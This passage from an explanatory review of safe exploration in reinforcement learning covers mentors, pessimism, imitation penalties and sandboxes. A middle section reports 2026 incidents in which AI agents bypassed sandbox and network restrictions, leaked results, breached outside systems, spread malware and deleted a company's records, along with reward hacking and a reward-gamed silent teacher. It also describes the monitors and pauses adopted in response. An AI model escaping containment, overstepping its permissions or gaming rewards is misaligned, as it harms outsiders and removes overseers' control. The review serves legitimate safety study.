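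Wachi and colleagues prove that MASE keeps every step within the threshold with high probability if the margins of error are valid and the emergency stop always works. They tested it on two Safety Gym tasks with a limit of 20 unsafe steps per episode, running each algorithm five times. MASE stayed within the limit in every episode. TRPO, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded it repeatedly, and Sauté RL, a method designed for strict limits, exceeded it in some episodes. MASE learned faster than Sauté RL but ended with less reward than the other methods. Wachi and colleagues attribute the lower reward to overcautious stops.

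This is the strongest experimental result of the group, though a robot could still pass with 20 unsafe steps in every episode. The theorem for this version of MASE assumes a fairly smooth cost, but the costs in Safety Gym jump from 0 to 1 when a step becomes unsafe, so the experiment is better evidence that the method works in practice than that the theorem applies. A car on a motorway also has no emergency stop that reliably puts it back where it started.

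### When the model is wrong

All of these guarantees depend on the model being correct. Suppose the ice on the pond can thin by 5 cm per metre, but the robot still assumes 2 cm. If it measures at least 14 cm at A, it will treat C as safe, but the ice at C may be only 4 cm thick, and the robot could fall through even though it made no mistake in its calculations.

Two readings one metre apart that differ by 5 cm would show that an L of 2 is too small, but no number of readings from smooth ice can show that L is large enough for the ice ahead. The designer could choose a larger L to be safe, but with L at 5, the guaranteed thickness at B is only 9 cm, so the robot never leaves A. Where safety changes abruptly, as at the edge of a stairwell, no useful L exists. Turchetta and colleagues accept that an agent cannot avoid every unsafe state if the safety function can jump and the agent has no prior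 knowledge of it.

A wrong prior causes similar problems for Moldovan and Abbeel's method. In the earlier example of a dark patch that might be a rug or a hole, suppose 10% of such patches are holes, but the robot's prior is 0.1%. After its sensor reports "no floor", the true chance of a hole is 50%, but the robot calculates 0.9%. It therefore drives onto the patch even with a safety level of 0.98. If the prior is too pessimistic, the robot may instead stop exploring, like the Bayesian agent that gave up on an action after one failure.

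A false belief about the starting policy can be even worse. Suppose the engineers program the robot to assume that a route leads to 0.014 falls per trip when the true figure is 0.05. The first algorithm of Liu and colleagues repeats that route until a pessimistic estimate of its fall rate drops below 0.017. With accurate data the estimate never drops that low, so the robot keeps falling once in twenty trips and never tries anything else. A person watching would soon notice, but the algorithm has no step for checking whether the starting policy is as safe as assumed.

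MASE depends on valid margins of error, and Wachi and colleagues admit that obtaining margins that work in general is "highly challenging".

Food has the same problem, because a death cap looks much like some edible mushrooms, and a forager who assumes that similar-looking mushrooms are equally safe can be confident and wrong. Shah's example is convincing because other people have already made the model reliable for restaurant food. The example shows that safe exploration in his sense is possible, but not that an agent in a new environment can tell when its own model is good enough.

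### Who supplies the starting knowledge?

Whoever chose the first safe set, the smoothness limit, the safe policy or the emergency stop could be called a teacher, as could whoever wrote the rules or built the simulation. Turchetta and colleagues call safe exploration hopeless unless the agent starts in a safe place. Stradi and colleagues cite a proof that, without further assumptions, an agent can't both keep regret low and meet its limits from the start, even in simple slot-machine problems, so they assume that it knows a strictly safe policy. Shah's confidence in his dinner also comes largely from cooks, inspectors and earlier diners.

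But the teacher in these methods may know very little. SafeMDP can start from a single safe state where the agent can stay put, so the initial policy can be to do nothing, and nobody needs to have done the task before. The simulated rover mapped most of the safe terrain without anyone showing it a route. A mentor who already did the task while satisfying the constraint would have given the rover far more to start from.

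The second answer is better for the first safe set. An agent that has stood on square A for an hour has some evidence, without any teacher, that A will hold it. The smoothness limit is harder to get because it describes ice the agent has never stood on. It has to come from physics, data about other ponds, or someone who knows this pond. The agent can gather the rest by itself, but if this limit is wrong, exploring more carefully will not reliably keep it safe.

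## Making mistakes recoverable with simulators, resets and sandboxes

A designer who can't be sure an agent's model of the world is accurate can still let it make mistakes where they do no lasting harm. This is the most common approach in practice. Ray and colleagues wrote in 2019 that most of the field's successes had depended on simulators, where agents can try things without meaningful consequences. An agent in a simulator still falls down the stairwell, often many times, but without catastrophe.

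### Adding a way back

A *simulator* is a program that calculates what would happen if the agent acted in the world. When a simulated robot falls, only some numbers in memory change, and the program can restore the old ones. An *episodic reset* returns the environment to a starting state at the end of each episode, either in a simulator or in a real room. A *sandbox* is an isolated computing environment that limits which files, programs and networks an agent can reach. If an agent that runs code wrecks everything in its sandbox, an engineer can delete the contents and load a clean copy.

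Simulators, resets and sandboxes all make the environment ergodic by construction. In the room with the stairwell, a reset returns the robot from the foot of the stairs to the starting cell, from which it can reach every other cell. Reloading a saved state does the same in a simulator, as does starting a clean copy of a sandbox, as long as the agent's actions inside the sandbox had no effect outside it.

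This also brings back the usual guarantees about regret, because a fall now costs the robot points only until the next reset.

### What simulators leave out

Suppose the real floor slopes slightly beside the stairwell. Each time the robot leaves one of the three middle-row cells above the stairs, it has a 1% chance of sliding into the stairwell. The designer didn't notice the slope, so the simulator doesn't include it. The robot practises for a million trips in the simulator, settles on the six-move route and, once its random moves stop, never falls. In the real room, each trip along the same route has about a 3% chance of ending in a fall, so about half of a batch of these robots would have fallen by their 23rd trip.

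More practice in the simulator would not have helped, because the simulator produces the same experience whether or not the real floor slopes. The robot is in the same position as it was at the two doors. The designer could vary the slope between simulated trips so that the robot learns to cope with different slopes, but someone would first have to realize that the real floor might slope.

Even an accurate simulator can teach a robot bad habits, because a simulated fall leads only to a reset. With the slope included, the shortest route still nets about 5.7 points per trip on average, compared with 4 for the detour through the top row, so the robot learns to take the risk. It would switch to the detour only if the penalty for each fall exceeded about 57 points, roughly what it earns in ten trips. The designer has to make the simulated penalty reflect the harm a real fall would do, or the robot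 will learn a policy that suits a world with resets.

Ray and colleagues expected simulators to become less adequate as reinforcement learning spread to very complex systems and to tasks involving people, who are hard to simulate. They regarded safe exploration as urgent mainly because they thought this would push developers to train agents directly in the real world.

### What resets leave behind

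A person can carry the cleaning robot back upstairs after a fall, but that does not repair a broken axle. If each fall has a 5% chance of breaking the axle, it will more likely than not have broken by the 14th fall. If the state includes the condition of the robot's parts, a reset that only moves the broken robot back to the starting cell does not restore the starting state.

Information is even harder to take back. AI companies now use reinforcement learning to train language models, the programs behind chatbots, as agents that run code and use other software tools. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a test in which such an agent improved a method for training a small language model. The agent was told to post the results only to an internal channel, but it got around its sandbox's restrictions and also posted them on a public code-sharing site,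 as the benchmark's own instructions asked. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The leak was fairly harmless, but deleting the sandbox could not have undone it.

A reset also deliberately preserves what the agent has learned, since learning is the purpose of training, but the agent keeps bad lessons as well as good ones. In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward without doing the task as intended, while training its model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of training and resumed from a saved copy that hadn't learned the behaviour. Anthropic also changed the training environments so that the model would not learn it again.

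In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks. Later it deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulated tests, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. It misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more than several released models. Another language model generated the results of every action in these tests, so they are only indirect evidence of what the model would do on a real network. But they suggest that mistakes in training can do lasting harm by changing the policy, even if the sandbox contains their immediate effects.

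### Agents that reached outside systems in 2026

On 20 September 2026, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got through a gap in the controls meant to keep it off the live internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company's report. The agent had to find information about a person from clues, using a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it tested the network, found a way out and asked a public chatbot for the capital of France. After getting an answer, it sent 18 more questions, 14 of which contained clues from the task.

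The stored copy of the web was in effect a simulator, and when the agent couldn't find the answer there, it looked for a way to the real web. Anthropic advises companies that test its models to check that every task has a solution, because agents faced with an impossible task often look for other ways to complete it. A poor simulator can therefore make an agent more likely to try to get out of its sandbox.

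OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert, but the run did not stop automatically as expected. People stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI decided not to resume training that model, even though the reward signal had correctly penalised the behaviour. A penalty comes only after the agent has acted, so it cannot prevent the first violation.

The incidents with the most serious known effects on outsiders occurred in evaluations, which measure a model's behavior without training it on the results. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents* reports that several OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity exam. They then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident in July.

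Anthropic found four incidents of its own, all in cybersecurity evaluations built by the same outside partner. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. One model uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Another attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and deleted some of the company's records. In both cases the damage was outside the sandbox, where Anthropic had no clean copy to load.

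Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning, and found no other case as severe. This is some evidence that its training runs had caused nothing comparable, but it isn't conclusive, because an earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four incidents.

The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave the agents internet access in its tests. Diario TI's *Anthropic frena las evaluaciones externas de IA tras incidentes de ciberseguridad* reports that the institute recorded 19 actions outside the permitted scope, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. The institute found no evidence that the actions caused damage. Because the agents already had internet access, the tests are better evidence of how agents behave outside a sandbox than of how well sandboxes contain them.

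### What the companies paused and changed

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work while they strengthened their controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and Anthropic report the August pauses. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports that the September pause lasted 11 days, in *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026).

| Company | Work paused | Duration |
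|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days, ending on 1 October |
| Anthropic | External cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly internal ones | Resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks; some still paused on 31 August |

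In August, OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It required stronger isolation for code that models write, and monitoring of all training and evaluation in which models above a certain capability use tools. It estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

Anthropic built a classifier that flags attempts to escape from a test environment, blocks the action before it runs and alerts a person. It made a modified version for training to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade the monitor.

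On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable models). Ideally, the documentation would be a *safety case*, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this standard an aspiration because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

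The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists planned measures that include reviewing training data, attacking the sandboxes to find gaps and keeping records that agents can't alter. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that several senior managers would review each safety case and any of them could veto the training run.

Under the same guidelines, a run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. That rule alone would not have stopped the September run, because a reviewer had acknowledged the alert and the delay came afterwards. According to 凤凰网, by November OpenAI had a system that automatically paused runs when its monitors detected a breach and could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

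OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) states that the responsible approach for now is to train frontier models without live internet access. This is almost the opposite of the move towards real-world training that Ray and colleagues expected, at least for these agents. The paper also warns against relying on sandboxes alone. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models keep trying to break out of them, which can reveal gaps but can't prove that none remain.

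On 30 November, Anthropic announced a six-week delay, but accounts differ on what was delayed. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a delay to a model's public release and limits on employees' use of it. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), relaying the news site TechCrunch, describes a delay to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It adds that Anthropic said the decision was unrelated to any safety incidents. If the delay was to pretraining, it had little to do with exploration, because a model does not learn by trial and error at that stage.

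### Was this exploration?

The companies do not treat the behaviour as an exploration problem. OpenAI calls it misalignment, a term it uses for getting around restrictions or pursuing goals beyond what people could reasonably expect. Anthropic blames recklessness and biased reasoning, by which it means that the models tended to explain away evidence that they had reached real systems. OpenAI's July account uses the word "explore" only in its everyday sense, for an agent looking around other machines.

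Still, some of the behaviour fits the definition of exploration. The agent in the September run almost certainly knew the capital of France, so asking the chatbot for it mainly tested whether the agent's route to the chatbot worked. In Shah's terms this was within-episode exploration, because the policy itself was looking for information it could use before the task ended. Having the training algorithm make fewer random moves would not reliably prevent it.

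An agent can be exploring when it tests a network to find out what is there, and still be wrong to ignore a restriction. The companies' description is more useful for deciding what to correct in the agent, while the exploration literature helps explain why a penalty after the event was not enough.

### After the laboratory

However good the containment is, it doesn't answer the objection from Plaut and colleagues that a general agent will meet unfamiliar situations after it leaves the laboratory, and that models often behave unpredictably in them. For example, a surgical robot can practise on simulated patients for years and still meet a patient whose anatomy the simulations didn't include.

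One reply is that most of the learning can still happen where mistakes do little harm. Suppose an agent will meet 10,000 kinds of situation in deployment, with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe the first time it meets each kind without preparation. If it learns to handle all of them in deployment, a catastrophe is almost certain. If it can safely learn to handle 99% of them in a laboratory first, 100 remain and the risk falls to about 9.5%. If it can learn 99.9% there, ten remain and the risk is about 1%.

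That is a large improvement, and it makes even incomplete simulators worth having. But the situations they miss are probably more dangerous than average, because designers tend to leave out what they didn't think of. The reply therefore supports doing as much learning as possible in the laboratory, but doesn't answer Plaut and colleagues' point about the remaining situations.

An agent may also fail to notice that it is no longer in a simulation. During its incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic later tested newer models in a simulated version of the same situation. The newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5, and did so only after stating that their environment was simulated. Because they were right, Anthropic is cautious about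 what the result implies for real systems.

OpenAI's July account proposes an intermediate step between the laboratory and full release. OpenAI gave a few employees monitored access to a model, paused access when the model misbehaved in ways that earlier tests had missed, and used those failures to build new tests before restoring access. Its September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, but the November account extends the safety reviews to internal and public use. Releasing a model in stages lets a company learn from mistakes that its simulators did not predict, as long as the first mistake of each kind is small enough to recover from.

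## Handing exploration to a mentor

When a company releases a model in stages, the model still makes the first mistake of each kind. Cohen and colleagues propose that a mentor make the uncertain moves instead. Alongside the destruction theorem, they present an agent called *Mentee*. On each move, it either lets the mentor choose the action or takes the action it expects to earn the most reward. The more it could learn by watching the mentor, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose.

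The mentor doesn't have to be good at collecting reward, but people must be able to trust it not to cause the harm they fear. For an agent that flies planes, the mentor would be a pilot. It could also be an existing program that people trust to be safe, and Mentee could learn to outperform that program.

### Measuring what the mentor could teach

Mentee starts with two sets of probabilities. The first covers every computable environment, and Mentee updates it after every move. The second covers a list of policies the mentor might follow, which must include the mentor's actual policy. Mentee updates these probabilities only after moves the mentor chose.

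Mentee measures a lesson by how far it shifts these probabilities, using the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

KL(new ‖ old) = Σ new × ln(new/old)

The sum runs over all the possibilities, and the unit is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits.

Suppose the cleaning robot is back in front of its two doors. It thinks the charger is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and that the mentor is equally likely to go either way. It then watches the mentor go left and find the charger. The probability that the charger is on the left rises from ½ to 1, an information gain of ln(1/½) = 0.69 nats. The probability that the mentor goes left also rises from ½ to 1, so the robot gains 1.39 nats in total.

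Before a lesson, Mentee calculates the *expected information gain* by averaging over the possible results. If the robot already assigns a 99% probability to the mentor going left, its expected information gain about the mentor is only 0.056 nats. The expected gain also shrinks as lessons are repeated. For a slot machine whose chance of paying could be anything from 0 to 1, the first pull gives 0.19 nats on average. After 50 wins and 50 losses, another pull gives an average of 0.005 nats.

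### The chance of deferring

Some lessons take several moves, such as the mentor's route to a distant charger. Mentee therefore considers stretches of every length m, including those that would have begun k moves ago. Let V(m, k) be the information that it expected, k moves ago, to gain by following the mentor for m moves. Its chance of deferring is

Σₘ Σₖ 1/(m²(m + 1)) × min{1, (η/m) × V(m, k)}

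where m runs over 1, 2, 3 and so on, k runs from 0 to m − 1 (but not back past the first move), and η is a constant that the designer chooses. The fractions are the same as in Inq's rule. Over all m and k they add up to 1, so the chance of deferring never exceeds 1. When Mentee has little left to learn from the mentor, every term is small.

The formula gives the robot a 58% chance of deferring if the two doors come on its first move, η is 1 and there is nothing else to learn. Otherwise it takes the door with the higher expected reward, and since it has no reason to prefer either, it picks the shaft half the time. Its total risk of falling is therefore about 21%. A larger η would not remove the risk, because k can only be 0 on the first move and the fractions then add up to 0.64, which limits the chance of deferring to 64%. This limit rises over time, to about 99.5% by the hundredth move.

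Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they make only the exploration safe, and that Mentee may still destroy itself when it acts on its own beliefs. One possible cause is that Mentee treats its beliefs about the mentor as independent of its beliefs about the world. If the mentor walks around a dark patch a hundred times, Mentee learns that the mentor avoids the patch but does not infer that the patch is dangerous. If Mentee's prior favours the patch being a rug, it may drive onto the patch on its next turn.

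### Why finite uncertainty is enough

Cohen and colleagues prove that if Mentee does not become more and more far-sighted, then with probability 1, its chance of deferring to the mentor goes to zero, and in the long run its policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's.

Both results depend on Mentee starting with finite uncertainty. An agent with 100 nats of uncertainty cannot expect to gain 0.1 nats on more than 1,000 occasions. If the chance of deferring kept returning to some fixed level forever, Mentee would keep following the mentor through informative stretches and would gain infinite information. That is impossible, so the chance of deferring must go to zero.

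By then, Mentee can accurately predict what would happen if it followed the mentor. It can also predict the results of its own policy, because it observes them all the time. If it were earning less reward than the mentor would, its predictions would show this and it would change its behaviour.

However, the theorem compares Mentee with the mentor starting from whatever situation Mentee has already reached, so, like asymptotic optimality, it does not rule out an early catastrophe. Its advantage over asymptotic optimality is that Mentee does not have to keep testing every possible heaven. Cohen and colleagues know of no agent that has a stronger guarantee in general environments and is not subject to their destruction theorem.

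### A test on a grid with traps

Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version of Mentee in a simulated 10-by-10 grid. Dispensers were at least five moves from the start and gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each cell held a trap with probability 0.2, and an agent that entered one received a reward of −30 on every later move. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random.

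Over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward on average than its mentor, Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling. The last three explored for themselves until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to its mentor on 6.7% of its moves (± 2.5 percentage points). It therefore needed only a little guidance, from a mentor who was poor at the task, to beat three agents with much stronger theoretical guarantees of performance.

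The grid suited Mentee, though. One move in a trap cancels the average reward from 40 moves at a dispenser, so an agent's ranking depends almost entirely on avoiding traps. Mentee's prior also made each unseen cell equally likely to be empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. The one in four chance of endless losses gave it good reason to avoid unknown cells when it acted for itself. An agent whose prior treated unknown cells as harmless would have faced a harder test.

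### Delegating until every hypothesis agrees

Vanessa Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* gives a stronger guarantee in a much smaller setting. The environment is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, and the agent knows the reward in each state. The agent also has a finite list of hypotheses, one of which must be true. Each hypothesis pairs a guess about where actions lead with a guess about how the mentor behaves. This pairing provides a link between the environment and the mentor's behavior that Mentee lacks, so the agent can learn what is dangerous from the mentor's choices.

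The link works because Kosoy requires the mentor to be *sane* in every state. A sane mentor never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and takes a long-term optimal action with probability above some fixed ε.

1. At regular intervals, it draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and adopts the best policy for it.
2. Before each move, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis implies that the mentor would never take the planned action in this state. If one does, the agent delegates the move.
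3. After each move, it updates its beliefs and drops any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold.

In the two-door example, the list has two hypotheses. Either the charger is on the left and the mentor goes left, or the charger is on the right and the mentor goes right. If the robot plans to go left, it delegates, because under the second hypothesis a sane mentor would never go left. The mentor's choice then rules out one hypothesis, and the robot no longer needs help. It faces no risk in the situation where Mentee had a 21% chance of falling.

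Kosoy bounds the number of delegations with the same kind of argument as Cohen and colleagues. An agent with 100 equally likely hypotheses has ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats to learn. The expected information gain from each delegation is at least some minimum, which depends on ε and the threshold, so the agent cannot keep delegating forever.

The regret bound depends on H = 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many future moves count in the agent's objective. Total regret grows at most in proportion to H^(3/4), and the number of delegations in proportion to H^(1/4). If H rises from 100 to a million, the bound on total regret grows 1,000-fold and the number of delegations about tenfold, while the bound on average regret per move falls to a tenth.

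This regret is measured from the first move against the best policy for the environment, so it includes the full loss from a fall. Suppose the best policy earns one point per move and an immediate fall would lose all of those points. An average regret of 0.01 then allows at most a 1% chance of such a fall. A robot that always delegated could not meet the bound, because a sane mentor may choose at random among the safe actions and earn far less than the best policy.

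The agent takes small risks, because the threshold might make it drop the true hypothesis. With ten hypotheses and a threshold of 0.1%, the chance of this is at most 0.9%. A bigger problem is that making the list of hypotheses ten times as long loosens the regret bound more than thirtyfold, and an agent in a real building would need a very long list to be sure of including the truth. The designer must also tune the algorithm to one value of γ in advance.

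### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, keep the general setting of Mentee but make the agent cautious when it acts for itself. Their *pessimistic* agent selects models of the world, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a level β. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case across those models.

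Suppose the robot thinks a dark patch is a rug with probability 90%, a hole with probability 9% and something else with probability 1%. With β at 0.8, the robot needs to consider only the rug, so it drives on. With β at 0.95, it must also consider the hole, and it stays off the patch because it plans for the worst case.

To decide whether to ask for help, the agent draws one world and one mentor policy at random from its beliefs and calculates what that mentor would earn in that world. It defers to the mentor if that amount exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. If its worst-case value is 0.4, the drawn mentor would earn 0.7, and the margin is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2, it defers with probability 15%. It always defers when its worst-case value is zero. At the two doors, each door leads to the shaft in one plausible world, so the robot always asks.

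Like Mentee, the pessimistic agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position, and its chance of asking the mentor goes to zero. Cohen and Hutter also prove a safety result that Mentee lacks. If an event has never happened, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't cause it unless the mentor does so first, even if nobody has described the event to the agent.

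The proof uses a twin of the true world in which reward drops to zero forever once the event happens. Until then, the twin behaves exactly like the true world, so no earlier experience can be evidence against it. As long as the twin is among the models the agent considers, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent does something else or defers. Heaven-10 had the same role in the destruction theorem, but there the untested action led to endless reward, so an agent that had to allow for that possibility kept trying new things instead of avoiding them.

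The chance that the agent breaks such a precedent by itself is at most

(1 − β)/(prior probability of the twin)

If the twin has a prior probability of one in a million, β must be 0.99999999 to bring this chance down to 1%. At a β of 0.99, the formula gives 10,000, which sets no limit because a probability cannot exceed 1. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the agent can rule out many false worlds and the true one gains weight. This should help a good deal, but it cannot change how probable the twin is compared with the true world, and the twin may stay very improbable if recognising the event takes a long program.

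The theorem also applies equally to good and bad novelties. A robot too pessimistic to be the first to break a vase may also never be the first to water a plant, if the two events are about equally easy to describe. And once a vase has broken, even if the mentor broke it, the theorem no longer gives any assurance that the robot won't break others.

The pessimistic agent can still improve on its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads and tails on each move. Heads earns one point and tails earns half a point, so the mentor averages 0.75 points. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent will choose heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. They also expect it to beat human mentors on harder tasks, because people often miss patterns that their own observations make 99% certain, but this argument is informal. They have no practical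 algorithm for the general case and report no experiments.

### Staying close to an imitation

Cohen and Hutter also show that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never takes an action that the mentor would never take. They name this result "Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do". Developers of language models pursue a similar aim more cheaply. They train a model to imitate human text, then train it further on rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the imitation. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the standard objective:

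maximise E[R] − λ × KL(agent ‖ imitation)

The best policy multiplies the imitation's probability of each output by e^(R/λ), where R is the reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty. It then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose λ is 1 and the imitation gives a harmful trick a probability of one in a million. If the trick earns 10 points more than anything else, the trained agent uses it about 2% of the time. If it earns 20 points more, the agent uses it 99.8% of the time. The agent is certain to avoid the trick, however many points the trick earns, only if the imitation gives it a probability of exactly zero.

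*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) argues that an open-minded imitation cannot give such guarantees in new situations. The mentor may be certain never to drive into a stairwell, but an imitator with limited data can't rule out that the mentor would. If it puts the chance at 1%, it is still an excellent imitation by the usual measure, because KL(mentor ‖ imitation) is only 0.01 nats. An agent that copies the imitation exactly, and so drives into the stairwell 1% of the time, incurs no penalty. But KL(agent ‖ mentor) is infinite, since the agent sometimes does something the mentor never does.

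The main theorem applies this to an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about the mentor and halves a hypothesis's prior weight for each extra bit in its program. Each hypothesis has a twin in which the mentor behaves the same until some new event, and then does whatever maximises the agent's reward. If describing the event and the switch takes 30 extra bits, the twin has at least 2⁻³⁰, or about a billionth, of the original's weight. The agent can therefore wait for the event and adopt the twin's behaviour while diverging from the imitator by a total of only about 30 bits, or 21 nats. This total doesn't grow with the length of time the agent keeps acting.

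More examples of the mentor's behaviour hardly help, because the twin fits all past behaviour as well as the original does. With more examples, some simple events are no longer new, but the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet grows extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

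The theorem is about an ideal Bayesian imitator, and no existing language model is one, so it is a warning about what could happen as models reason more carefully and approach that ideal. It also matters only where nearly maximal reward is a bad sign, as it would be for an agent that could seize control of its own reward. A penalty that looks strict may not stop such an agent.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

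To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The agent started from Mixtral, a language model that had learned only to predict text, and an unmodified copy of Mixtral played the student. For each of the student's replies, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1, depending on how positive another program judged the reply to be. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (short pieces of text). Instead of penalizing the agent for KL divergence from Mixtral, the researchers capped the total at 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

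With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral and scored 0.5. The teacher used much of its budget on the first few empty replies. Later ones used little of it, because Mixtral had picked up the pattern and predicted more of them. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more empty replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it stayed silent only some of the time.

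Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared the conversations. It preferred the original Mixtral to the agent with 20 nats 89% of the time, and to the agent with 10 nats 85% of the time.

A budget of 10 nats lets the agent make a behaviour certain if the imitation model gives it a probability of one in 22,026. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers keep silent after a remark like "I didn't want to bother you" in even one in 22,000 conversations. If they are right, the agent moved further from human teachers than from the model that imitates them, as the theory predicts. They did not measure how often real teachers fall silent, so their estimate is a plausible guess.

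They also tried longer conversations with the same total divergence budget, so the budget per token was smaller. Silence did not become rarer, and with a total budget of 20 nats it became more frequent. They therefore advise developers to monitor the total divergence, since the average per token can be small even when an agent no longer behaves like a human.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows an agent using a small budget to steer an imitation into a simple and unhelpful pattern. But the agent did not wait for an unprecedented event, and its rude silence was far from catastrophic. The reward was also crude, and a better one would not have given half a point for silence.

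### Asking instead of guessing

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues suggest a *pessimistic imitator*, which keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the mentor and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those hypotheses assigns to it.

| Hypothesis | Mentor turns left | Mentor turns right |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% |
| Second | 60% | 40% |
| Third | 100% | 0% |
| Pessimistic imitator | 50% | 0% |

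The bottom row adds up to only 50%, and the imitator uses the other 50% to ask the mentor for help. As long as the true hypothesis is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the mentor does, so any agent within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the mentor. If the mentor would never take an action, an agent with a finite budget can't take it either. The paper describes the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

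The imitator also asks for help less often over time. If you cube its probability of asking on each move and add up the results over all moves, the total is finite. If that probability stayed at one in ten, the total would be infinite, because every move would add 0.001.

Nobody could test the remedy, because Cohen and colleagues know of no practical way to build such an imitator. They think a group of separately trained models might serve as the set of plausible hypotheses, but hesitate to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible, because the group might omit the hypothesis that matters. They also accept that staying this close to human behaviour may limit how far an agent can surpass people.

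### How the guarantees compare

| Agent | Setting | What the mentor must be | Guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentee | Any computable environment | On the agent's list of possible mentors; safe enough to explore for it | Deferral fades to zero; in the long run, at least the mentor's level from wherever the agent is | Safety when the agent acts for itself |
| Delegative agent | A finite list of finite Markov decision processes, with known rewards | Never enters a trap; has some minimum chance of acting optimally in every state | Low regret from the first move, with few delegations | Anything, if the truth is not on the list |
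| Pessimistic agent | A very broad, countable set of environments | On the agent's list; safe enough to go first | Mentee's two guarantees; probably never the first to cause a given event | Protection after the first time; a practical algorithm |
| Agent near an ordinary imitation | Any computable behaviour | A source of trusted examples | Never does what the imitation gives zero probability | Closeness to the mentor in new situations |
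| Agent near a pessimistic imitation | Any computable behaviour | On the imitator's list; available to answer | Very probably as close to the mentor as the budget requires | Being able to act without help; a practical algorithm |

Only Kosoy makes the mentor's safety a condition of the theorem. The guarantees for Mentee and the pessimistic agent hold even if the mentor is reckless, so they allow the agent to hand its exploration to someone who may destroy the agent. Designers therefore have to check separately how the mentor behaves in the situations that the agent will hand over. For example, a pilot with a perfect record in normal flight may never have taken over a plane that a program had already put into a spin.

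The mentor's time is the other constraint. Mentee and the pessimistic agent are guaranteed to ask questions only rarely in the end, but the guarantee has no deadline, so it is of little use to a mentor who has to be on call for the first ten years. Kosoy can limit the number of questions in advance, but only for an agent whose designer can list every world it might be in.

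## Asking for help only in unfamiliar situations

Plaut and colleagues limit the number of questions in advance without needing a list of possible worlds. Their agent acts in a Markov decision process that never resets and may have traps and infinitely many states. On any move, it can ask a mentor, who replies with the action they would take. The aim is for both the agent's average regret per move, measured against the mentor, and the share of moves on which it asks to go to zero as the run gets longer.

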